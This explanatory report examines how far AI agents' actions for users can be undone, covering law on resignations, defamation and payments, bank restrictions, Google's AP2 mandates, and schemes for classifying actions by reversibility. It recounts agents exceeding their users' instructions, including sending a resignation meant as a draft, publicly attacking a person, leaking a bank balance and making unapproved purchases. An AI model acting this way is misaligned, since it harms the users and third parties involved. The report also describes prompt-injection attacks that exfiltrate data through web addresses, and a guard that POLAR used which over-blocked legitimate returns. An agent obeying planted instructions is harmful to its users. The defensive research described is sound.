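Employees generally have no cooling-off period after resigning. The UK Labour Law Blog (2024) explains that under the common law, an employee can end the contract without the employer's consent by giving the notice it requires. The notice can be spoken or written unless the contract says otherwise, though it presumably has to reach the employer. The job ends when the notice period runs out, and the employee cannot withdraw the notice unless the employer agrees.

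In the United States, if UETA applies, an emailed resignation counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages and can retrieve it from, even if nobody has seen it. UETA's comment leaves open what happens if the sender recalls the message from the mailbox, so recalling an unread resignation may not cancel it.

British tribunals sometimes find that a person who used words of resignation did not really resign. The leading decision is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *R Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023), which an Employment Tribunal later treated as such in *Tony Nixon v Burslem Snooker Hall Ltd*. Omar supervised sessions at a legal advice centre. According to his employer, he resigned in anger twice in early February 2020, and each time his manager told him to calm down and refused to accept his resignation.

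On February 19 he lost his temper again. The employer said he had given a month's notice, but he said he had shouted that he was "done with the organisation" and was off because he'd had enough. They met that afternoon and later disputed whether he and his manager had agreed to go on working together. Two days later, the chief executive told him that his manager could no longer work with him and that his resignation would stand. He emailed on February 23 to retract it, but the employer refused.

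A tribunal ruled against Omar, and he appealed. Judge Stout sent the case back for a new hearing because the tribunal had not established what he said or how he seemed at the time. She held that a resignation takes effect if a reasonable bystander in the employer's position would conclude that the employee said they were resigning immediately or giving notice, and "really intended" it. The employee's unspoken intention is irrelevant. Later events can help to show what the employee really intended at the time, but an employee who changes their mind can take back the resignation only if the employer agrees.

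The difference between these can be very small. Judge Stout discusses an earlier case, *Denham*, in which an employee resigned to a supervisor while stressed and depressed. The resignation stood even though the employee withdrew it over the weekend, before the personnel department had read the letter.

Omar spoke for himself, and the judgment does not deal with software, so applying the judgment to an agent's email is an extrapolation. Suppose Ben asks his agent to draft a resignation letter for him to think over. On Friday evening, the agent emails the letter to Ben's manager, giving a month's notice. Ben finds out on Monday.

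If the email counts as Ben's act, much of the test favours the employer. The words clearly give notice, and the manager didn't know that Ben planned to think it over. Tribunals have doubted resignations by people who were angry, immature, mentally impaired or under extreme pressure, partly because the employer could see that something was wrong. An agent is likely to write a calm, polite letter with none of these signs. Judge Stout adds that written notice normally indicates thought and care, which makes it harder to dispute. This is an example of Fuller's cautionary function, but Ben's agent wrote the email when Ben had not decided anything.

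Ben also has some good arguments. The reasonable bystander knows whatever the manager knew or should have known. If the email was labelled as sent by an AI agent, or if Ben had spent Friday afternoon planning next year's projects with his manager, the manager would have had reason to check. Ben can also argue that he has not changed his mind, because he never decided to resign. In *Willoughby*, which Judge Stout relies on, the Court of Appeal described the exceptional cases as ones where the person can show that they never intended to give notice. This fits Ben better than it fits someone who shouted "I quit", meant it, and soon changed their mind.

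The facts of *Willoughby* are less helpful to Ben. A manager wrongly believed that an employee had agreed to become self-employed and sent her a letter ending her employment. He tried to correct the mistake when she objected, but the court held that the letter bound the company. Ben could answer that the manager, unlike him, meant to send the letter. A log showing that Ben asked only for a draft would support him, though a strict tribunal might give it little weight because Ben's own manager could not have seen the log on Friday.

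Ben's chances probably depend on what his manager knew and how quickly Ben explains. Judge Stout sets no time limit on later evidence, but she warns that the longer the delay, the more it will look like a change of mind. If the agent also handles Ben's incoming mail and files away the manager's reply, Ben could lose weeks.

An email saying "I quit today" might be easier to undo than one giving a month's notice. The UK Labour Law Blog argues that leaving without notice breaches the contract, which then ends only if the employer accepts the breach. Judge Stout disagrees because she thinks giving too little notice is unlikely to be a serious enough breach to need acceptance. An employee would be unwise to rely on the distinction.

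Even if Ben wins, he may not get his job back. An employer that treats an unintended resignation as final may have dismissed the employee, who can then claim unfair dismissal if eligible. Tribunals usually award money and rarely order the employer to take the person back.

### Published statements

A public post has no single recipient who can release the user from it. If the post harms someone's reputation, the main body of law that applies is defamation. The statement generally has to be false, damage an identifiable person, and be communicated to at least one other person, so a message in a small group chat can qualify. Liability can begin with the first reader, and deleting the post afterwards does not cancel it.

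Deleting a post still stops new readers from seeing the original and can reduce the damages. Under the single-publication rule, which most US states follow and England adopted in 2013, the time limit for suing normally runs from the first publication, so leaving the post online does not usually give the person it harmed more time. That limit is one year in England and one or two years in many US states.

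In the United States, a user who never read their agent's post may have a defence to a defamation claim. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and a user who never saw the post can hardly have known. A private person suing over a matter of public concern must show at least negligence, and letting an agent publish claims about real people without review could well be negligent. A person attacked in public may also have no claim if the attack is opinion, which generally isn't defamatory unless it implies false facts. Much of the agent MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh was opinion, such as the accusation of "gatekeeping".

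A retraction does more than deleting the statement because it tells readers it was false. Many US states limit damages when a publisher corrects a statement promptly, although some of these laws protect only news organisations. California's statute, for example, covers newspapers, broadcasters and some online news publications, so it probably would not help someone whose agent posted on a personal account.

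Under a 1993 uniform act that only a few US states have adopted, a publisher who makes a timely and sufficient correction is usually liable in defamation only for provable economic loss. The correction has to be reasonably likely to reach substantially the same audience as the original. In England, a publisher can make a formal offer of amends, which includes a suitable correction, an apology and compensation. Accepting the offer ends the claim against that publisher, and a refused offer can be a defence if the publisher had no reason to believe that the statement was false and defamatory.

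It is difficult to get a correction to everyone who saw the original statement. MJ Rathbun apologised in a separate post and left the attack online, so anyone who followed a direct link could read the accusation without seeing the apology. Screenshots and archives can also preserve the original post after its author deletes or corrects it.

Defamation law does not help a user whose agent reveals something true. When Shane Mac's agent posted his bank balance to his company's Slack, the balance was correct, so there was no false statement to retract. The law also does not help when an agent publishes an insulting opinion under the user's name and mainly harms the user. The user can delete the post, explain what happened and apologise, but no legal procedure can make readers forget it or believe that an agent wrote it.

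## Payments made by agents and how they are reversed

A payment is often easier to reverse than a public post, because it goes through a bank or card company that can sometimes return the money. Whether it can depends on how the agent paid and why the user objects. Payment rules handle theft and non-delivery fairly well but rarely help a user whose own agent bought the wrong thing.

### Cards, bank transfers, instant transfers and cryptocurrency

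A seller can refund a payment made by any route. If the seller refuses, a US consumer has these options:

| Route | Who else can return the money | Usual time limit | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The card issuer | 60 days from the statement by law, and often 120 days under card network rules | Unauthorised use, wrong amount, non-delivery, goods not as agreed |
| Debit card | The customer's bank | 60 days from the statement by law, with network rules sometimes adding more | Unauthorised use or wrong amount by law, with network rules adding non-delivery |
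| Ordinary bank transfer | The customer's bank | 60 days from the statement for an unauthorised transfer, five banking days for the sender's bank to reverse a duplicate or wrong amount | Unauthorised transfer or processing error |
| Instant transfer | The recipient, or the customer's bank from its own funds | Final within seconds, but 60 days from the statement to report it as unauthorised | Unauthorised transfer or processing error |
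| Cryptocurrency | The recipient | None | The recipient's goodwill, or a court order |

To dispute a card payment, the customer complains to the card issuer, which can send the charge back to the seller's bank. The seller may contest this chargeback with evidence, and if neither side concedes, the card network decides. Wire transfers, which people use for large sums such as a house deposit, are much harder to reverse because once the recipient's bank accepts one, the sender generally needs that bank's agreement to cancel it.

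The sender's bank cannot take back an instant transfer without the recipient's cooperation. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, treats person-to-person payments as electronic fund transfers in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. If a thief makes such a payment, the bank may therefore owe the customer a refund even if it never recovers the money.

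Cryptocurrency payments usually involve no bank that can reverse them. After the network confirms a payment, only whoever controls the receiving address can send it back. If an agent sends bitcoin to an anonymous stranger, the payment is therefore usually irreversible, while a card purchase for the same amount from a shop that accepts returns is compensable.

### When the user willingly gave the agent access

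Regulation E, the federal rule for electronic transfers from consumer bank accounts, limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers, including debit card payments. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss owes at most $50, and one who reports it later may owe up to $500. A customer who waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer can lose everything a thief takes after those 60 days. The bank must investigate promptly and correct an error within one business day of finding it.

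These limits apply only if the transfer was unauthorised, meaning that someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The regulation does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this rule to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. The customer is "fully liable" until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

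An AI agent does not fit the comment neatly, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. But the user probably loses either way. If the agent is only a tool, as DeMott argues, the customer started the transfer. If the company running the agent counts as the person who started it, the customer gave that company access. Calling the purchase an "incorrect" transfer doesn't help the user either, since the bank moved exactly the amount it was told to move.

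Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, so a secret limit on an assistant's spending gives the cardholder little protection. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a federal appeals court held a company liable for about $89,000 of fuel that a pilot had charged to its card. The company had given him apparent authority by handing him the card, even if it had forbidden those purchases.

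Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute billing errors, including charges for goods that never came or did not match the order. They have 60 days from the statement to write to the issuer, which must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. This is more useful than Regulation E if a seller sends the wrong shirt, but there is no billing error if the agent ordered the wrong shirt and the seller sent it. The eggs that Operator bought for Geoffrey Fowler were not a billing error either, because they arrived as ordered.

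In one of the CFPB's examples, a customer shares account details with a company, and a fraudster hacks the company, steals the details and moves the customer's money. That transfer is unauthorised even though the customer shared the details willingly. The same reasoning should apply when a thief steals a bank login from an agent's developer and uses it to move money.

Regulation E's examples don't settle whether a customer is covered if a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them by sending money. The criminal never obtains the login, and the agent uses access that the customer gave it. A bank could compare this to a customer who is tricked into sending money personally, which the regulation generally does not cover. The customer could reply that nobody with authority chose the payment and that a fraudster effectively started it.

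### The UK and EU rules

The UK and EU also distinguish authorised from unauthorised payments. A customer generally has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear the first £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, or the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A European bank could argue that giving an unapproved agent a password and the codes sent to the customer's phone was grossly negligent. In the US, the CFPB does not let banks use a customer's carelessness to increase the customer's liability under Regulation E.

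European law does more to stop the agent before it pays. It requires customers to authenticate most online payments with two factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and to approve a specific amount and payee. Exceptions include some small payments and payments to trusted payees. An agent that can't use the customer's phone should be unable to complete this step. But the approval screen might show "€180, airline" without the travel date, so a customer could approve a ticket for the wrong day without noticing.

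The UK has two further protections, but neither really covers an agent's mistake. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company share the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, so it applies only if the seller has done something wrong. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have also had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. This doesn't cover an agent's mistaken purchase from an honest shop.

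### Agents inside US bank accounts

Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Scoop*, wrote that in October 2026 the largest American banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents their logins, which most banks' terms forbid. Mills's unnamed sources also described agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

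There is little evidence for that last claim. The same sources told Mills that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, so an action that looks independent may be one the customer requested. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although sources said it had begun blocking outside agents. The report does not include the number of accounts involved or the amount of money lost.

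Other banks had already announced restrictions. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can share read-only data with certain providers. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and it is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise. JPMorgan Chase also said it would block agents.

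The banks' worries about security are reasonable, but the banks also have a commercial motive. According to Albu, lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, adds that several of the largest US banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

In November, banks addressed liability for AI agents' transactions. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports that Citi changed its online agreement to warn customers about outside agents. Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* that its new terms, which took effect on November 24, would apply to anyone who continued to use its online services. The terms treat an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification"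 (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) describes banks telling customers that they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked.

Such terms may change little for mistakes, because Regulation E already holds customers liable when someone they gave access to exceeds their authority. They could conflict with federal law for hacks, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under the Act. The CFPB accepts that a customer may actually have authorised a third party, but a bank can't make a thief's transfer authorised by saying so in a contract.

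Regulators have moved more slowly than the banks. In September, Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year, while state attorneys general were urging Congress to address it. On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies were unfair to customers. Financial services lawyers expect court cases, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

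### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Banks struggle with agents partly because a login identifies the account an instruction came from but not the task behind it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches a signed permission, called a mandate, to each purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate for what the agent may buy and another for how it may pay.

If the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

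1. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout with the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app. This screen must run on ordinary, predictable code with no language model involved.
3. The user reads the checkout on that screen and signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, and sometimes to the card network. If it passes their checks, the agent gets a payment credential for this purchase.
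5. The agent gives the merchant that credential and the Checkout Mandate. The merchant checks that the user approved the same checkout it offered, then takes the payment.
6. The merchant and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

A user who will be away signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits instead of a finished order. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* lists allowed merchants and acceptable items among the limits on the checkout side. On the payment side, the user can set a budget, an amount range, allowed payees and the dates on which the agent may pay, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. The agent later fills in a specific order and signs it with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider must reject an order that breaks a limit they can see.

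To protect privacy, each company receives only part of the record.

| Participant | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout Mandate | The order matches its offer and the user's limits on items |
| Credential provider and, where involved, card network | Payment Mandate | The payment meets the user's limits on amount, payee and date |
| Merchant's payment processor | Payment credential | The credential is valid for this checkout |

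In a dispute, an investigator has to link the mandates and receipts from the purchase. The Payment Mandate contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order. The investigator recalculates the hash from the merchant's checkout, compares it with the one in the mandate, and matches each receipt to its mandate. If everything matches, the records are evidence of what the user and each company saw. AP2 does not yet have an automatic way for a card network to obtain the Checkout Mandate, so the network would have to ask the merchant or the agent for it.

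The procedure is weak at the start because the agent drafts the mandates from its own understanding of the request. If it misunderstands, the user may sign a mandate that contains the mistake, and the signature then becomes good evidence against them. The protocol protects an order from tampering after the user signs it, but only the user can catch an earlier error, by reading the mandate before signing.

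### A record without a refund

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, makes a related criticism. Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The headline describes Google's records as "no help" when an agent buys something the user did not approve.

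That criticism goes a little too far. A shop following AP2 would refuse Luitel's order because the user never signed a mandate to buy anything. The criticism is much stronger when the agent uses a card already saved on an ordinary shopping site, as Operator did, because no mandate is needed there. It is also right about refunds, since AP2 has no rule requiring anyone to repay a user for an unwanted purchase, and version 0.2 puts the details of dispute resolution "outside the scope" of the specification.

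A primary objective of AP2's first version was to provide "supporting evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability and liability", not refunds, which left the networks to decide who pays. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, that version also had an illustrative table of who might be liable in various cases, including when the agent made a wrong choice with or without the user's approval. Until a network or a legislature imposes liability on banks and shops, a user with perfect records may still have nobody to claim from, though Google could reasonably answer that a technical standard cannot impose that liability.

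Luitel proposes that the agent's provider turn each request into limits that other companies can enforce, and show them to the user before the agent starts. A bill before the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also have the government's standards institute identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated a task. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require one chain of evidence from the request to the final charge. The bill is another proposal about records, so it would not by itself lead to a refund for the shirt.

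Card networks are in a better position to offer refunds. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, American Express is the only credit card provider that currently offers protection against incorrect AI purchases. This covers the case that AP2 leaves open, though users would need to check which agents and purchases qualify. Visa Intelligent Commerce is closer to AP2. It gives the agent a substitute for the card number, lets the user set spending limits and conditions, and uses purchase data to enforce them and help with disputes.

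### A $180 ticket for the wrong day

Suppose Clara asks her agent to book a flight to Denver on Saturday for up to $200. She signs open mandates with a $200 budget, the airline as the only payee, and one ticket to Denver as the permitted item. The agent buys a $180 ticket for Friday that she can't change or return.

The $200 budget doesn't stop the agent from buying the $180 ticket. The limit on payment dates doesn't either, because it controls when the agent may pay, not when Clara flies. But the budget then has only $20 left, so the agent can't buy a second ticket to try to fix its mistake. If Clara had instead given it a card with a limit of $200 per purchase, it could have bought another $180 ticket, for a total of $360.

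The records all agree. The airline has a Checkout Mandate for one ticket to Denver, and the credential provider has a Payment Mandate for up to $200. Clara's original message, which includes the word "Saturday", proves that the agent made a mistake, but it is in the agent provider's logs and the airline never saw it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that such logs can also help a provider show that the user authorised the agent, so they may support the provider's case as well as Clara's.

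Clara disputes the charge with her credit card company and will probably lose. She gave the agent permission to pay, so the charge was authorised, and the airline is offering the exact flight the agent ordered. Paying by debit card or instant transfer would not have given her a better argument. She could complain to the agent's provider, but its terms may disclaim liability.

She still needs to travel on Saturday, and that ticket now costs $190. Her trip costs $370, of which $180 is wasted. If her card had protection against agents' mistakes and the purchase qualified, she could get the $180 back.

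A limit on the travel date would have prevented Clara's loss. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, as long as they specify the data format and how to check it. If the mandate had included "Saturday" in a form that the airline's software could read, the airline would have had to reject the Friday order.

For flights at least a week away, US rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. Clara could also have recovered the whole $180 for her "non-refundable" ticket if she had booked two weeks ahead with an airline that allows such cancellations and had noticed the wrong date within a day.

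## Classifying actions by whether they can be undone and whom they commit

Clara found out about the Friday ticket after her agent had bought it. To ask her first, the agent would have had to identify the purchase as one worth asking about. Researchers have mostly approached this problem by sorting actions according to how well someone can recover from them.

### The five Reversibility Classes

Reversibility Classes (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026), the most detailed of these schemes, puts each tool call in one of five classes.

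| Class | Criterion | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a calendar | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The user can bring back the earlier state in full, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private draft that has a version history | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a table with a $200 cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
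| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, passwords, availability or physical things also belong here | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or make good | Emailing a stranger | Never act without explicit permission |

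The class describes what happens if the call works as intended, so the scheme does not cover malfunctions. A call with several effects takes the class of the effect that is hardest to recover from. Unclassified tools go in R4.

R1 has the strictest test because it lets an agent change something without asking. An action must meet all three conditions for being restorable, including that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A restaurant booking fails that condition even if cancelling is free, because the restaurant has already held the table.

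Because of the condition about outsiders, deliberately sending content to an outsider is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. An operator can lower the class of some other actions by documenting a reason, such as a system that saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, but no backup can lower the class of a disclosure.

The rule is less clear when a change also notifies people. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar emails twelve attendees, the scheme classifies the action only by whether the user can move the meeting back. A stricter reader could count the emails as a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi accept that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

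*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four similar classes but lists a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Its only test is whether the result would be acceptable under the user's new instructions. That seems right for an email with the wrong meeting time, which a second email fixes completely, but wrong for one that contains someone's medical records. Each scheme puts all emails in one class, so each misclassifies some of them.

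### Comparing the labels with MCP's hints

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, using AI assistance to draft the labels. They put 333 tools (62%) in R0, 115 (21%) in R4, and only 88 in the three classes between.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a simpler vocabulary of four yes-or-no hints that a tool's maker can attach to the tool. It also specifies what other software should assume if a hint is missing.

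| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, as well as add them | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

The defaults assume the worst about a tool with no hints. But Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post on the project's blog, warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Software therefore has to ignore hints from untrusted servers, at least when deciding whether to skip a confirmation. The hints also have no field for how to undo an action, what that would cost, or whether the action commits anyone.

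To compare the two systems, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and all other open-world tools became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination of hints produces R2, because no hint records whether a refund or cancellation is possible.

The researchers found usable hints for 481 of the 536 tools. For 118 of those 481 (24.5%), the class indicated by the hints differed from the researchers' own label. It was higher than their label for 85 tools and lower for 33.

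If an agent asks before using any tool rated R2 or higher, about half of these differences would not change whether it asks. For instance, the hints moved 32 tools from R3 to R4, and the agent would ask at either level. The other 61 differences would change whether it asks. An agent following the hints would use 20 tools without asking that it would ask about under Waghmare and Sufi's labels, including ten with a read-only hint that the researchers had put in R4. It would also ask about 41 tools that it would use without asking under the labels.

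This does not show that the hints were wrong, because the labels were only drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and found too little evidence to rate two. Of the other 148, Sufi agreed with 75, rated 67 higher and rated six lower. The review was not independent, since Sufi is a coauthor and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. The 51% agreement is also not an estimate for the whole set, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool and agreement was much higher for R0, at 28 of 34.

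Sufi disagreed most with the R1 labels, keeping one of the 31 tools in that class and moving the other 30 to a higher class, where the agent would have to ask before using them. Some of the disagreements throughout the review came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change and who could carry out the recovery. Tool descriptions often don't include this information. An operator who let agents use all 31 tools without asking would be relying on labels that Sufi, one of the scheme's creators, mostly rejected on review.

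### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi next estimated how often a gate based on the classes would interrupt an agent, and whether it would stop attacks. They used 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on two public test suites. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. The researchers worked out from the recorded tool calls, without rerunning the agent, where each policy would have made the agent stop and ask.

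Their main policy, the session guard, also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless someone has approved the destination in advance. The blog post on MCP hints explains why the whole session matters. A tool that searches email is harmless by itself, but becomes dangerous if the agent also reads web pages written by strangers and can send messages. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

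| Policy | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard held all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the simple rule of asking before every write, and asked for approval nine more times. It caught those 11 because it treated a web visit as a way for data to leave. An attacker can trick an agent into putting private data in the web address it requests, so opening a page can leak data even though it looks like reading. Without that assumption, the guard did no better than the simple rule.

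The score of 29 out of 29 also covers only the successful attacks that the researchers could link to a particular action. The attacker's goal was met in 47 of the 949 runs with planted instructions. The researchers also had to match the test suites' 106 tools to classes themselves, because these were not the tools they had labelled.

The results suggest that the guard is unlikely to reduce interruptions. It would have asked the user about roughly 22% of the calls in harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Saving copies of private files first, so that some edits counted as restorable, removed only one of the 1,904 requests. The replay also cannot show whether a user would have refused the 29 attack actions when asked.

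### Experiments in which undo failed or erased later work

An action is often labeled R1 because an undo command exists for it. Waghmare and Sufi tested several such commands on text files, Git (which programmers use to record versions of their code), the small database system SQLite, and unsaved text in web browsers.

| What happened | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited a file, then a colleague edited another paragraph | Restore the saved copy | The colleague's edit disappeared |
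| The same | Merge the versions, removing only the agent's edit | The colleague's edit survived |
| The agent saved an ordinary version in Git | Move Git's record back one version | The earlier state returned |
| The agent saved a version that completed a merge | The same | The files returned, but Git lost its record of the pending merge |
| The agent saved a version, then a colleague saved another | The same | Git's record lost the colleague's version and kept the agent's |
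| The agent created a database table, then someone added a row | Delete the table | The new row disappeared |
| The agent changed a database row | Use the database's rollback command | The command failed because the change was already final |
| The agent closed a tab with unsaved text in a plain text box | Reopen the tab | The text returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari |

Deleting the agent's table left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted. A test that compared only those two states would have recorded a perfect recovery, even though a colleague had lost a row of work. A safer procedure checks for later changes and undoes nothing if it finds any. In these experiments, this procedure protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place until a person could deal with it.

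Some of the labels needed conditions. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled a Git commit as R1, but the standard undo did not fully restore the earlier state during a merge. Closing a browser tab is even harder to label. Text the user had typed came back in all three browsers if the website had saved each keystroke on the user's computer, but in none of them if the text was in a rich-text editor that had not saved it. The agent makes the same tool call in both cases and usually can't tell which kind of page it is closing.

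The researchers chose these cases to probe particular labels, so the results do not show how often undo fails in ordinary use. Later edits always came after the agent had finished, and the experiments did not test a colleague typing while the undo ran. The scheme's software passed all 738 checks of its classification rules, which shows that it follows them. The expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks do not show whether the rules are right.

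### POLAR's search for a way back

Reversibility Classes relies on a label that someone wrote in advance. *POLAR* (October 2026) instead searches for a way to reverse each proposed action before the agent takes it. The search still needs a manually written list of which tools reverse which others. POLAR combines this list with the current state of the user's records, such as their bookings, and tries to assemble a sequence of inverse actions. It scores each step from 0 to 1.

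| How the agent's action can be reversed | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| It is reversible while a certain condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool reverses it at a cost | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It reaches outside the system, as a message or delivery does | 0 |

Here w is the list author's confidence in the entry, and "loss" is the author's estimate of what remains lost, such as a fee. The whole sequence scores as much as its weakest step:

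score of the sequence = minimum of the scores of its steps

POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

In an example with made-up numbers, an agent plans to change a traveller's seat and then move the traveller to a later flight. Another call can reverse the seat change exactly, with a confidence of 0.95, so that step scores 0.95. The traveller can return to the old flight for a fee. With a confidence of 1 and a loss of 0.25, this step scores 1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75. The plan therefore scores 0.75, and POLAR blocks it. If the fee were smaller and the loss only 0.10, the step would score 0.90 and the agent could go ahead. If the plan also included emailing the hotel about the later arrival, it would score 0 regardless of the email's content.

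POLAR was tested with six fairly small models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ²-bench. It raised the average task reward, where 1 would mean success on every task, in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, including Qwen3-8B, which went from 0.351 to 0.462. On retail tasks, five of the six did worse, and the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

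The retail losses may have occurred because the calls POLAR blocked most often there were returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which customers often request. The list marks these calls as reaching outside the system, so they score zero. But a customer who wants to return an order does not need protection from a return that is hard to reverse.

It is also unclear how much the search for inverses contributes to the gains. The airline list has no exact inverses, so a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses refused nearly every change. In a separate set of runs, that version improved Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, while the full version improved it by 0.080. Refusing to change bookings may therefore explain most of the benefit. The scores are also less finely graded than the formula suggests. POLAR gave only four different scores to 979 plans it approved: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81.

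The paper stresses that reward measures completed tasks, not prevented harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the study can't show how many refusals were useful. POLAR's advantage over a label is that it can show a user the exact steps it would take to undo an action, or the step where it got stuck. But it doesn't carry out those steps to check that they work, and the Git and database experiments show how a plausible undo can fail.

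### The Apple taxonomy of interface actions

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from Apple and the University of Washington, began with the effects that people care about. In four workshops, 12 experts on AI and user interfaces discussed which phone actions they would not want an assistant to take without confirmation. The researchers used these discussions to define 10 general categories of effect and 35 subcategories.

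In the taxonomy, reversibility can change over time. A messaging app might let a user retract a message for only two minutes, and an order is simple to cancel before it ships but has to be returned afterwards. A separate category covers what remains after the reversal, such as an editing history or a confirmation email. Reversibility Classes also allows for time limits, but only as an optional detail attached to a class.

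Zhang and colleagues also included effects on other people. One category, "social perception changes", covers actions that affect how others judge the user, such as posting a strong opinion. This is closer to an identity-binding act than anything in the other schemes. The taxonomy has no equivalent category for legal commitment, though. A purchase counts as a transaction, but a resignation by text message would most naturally fall under communication, along with every other text.

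To test the taxonomy, 15 people recorded 250 phone actions they would be uncomfortable leaving to an AI agent. Trained annotators then classified the usable recordings, along with samples from two existing datasets. Two annotators looked at each action, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on the overall level of impact 95% of the time, but on reversibility only 55.5% of the time, even with a detailed set of options to choose from.

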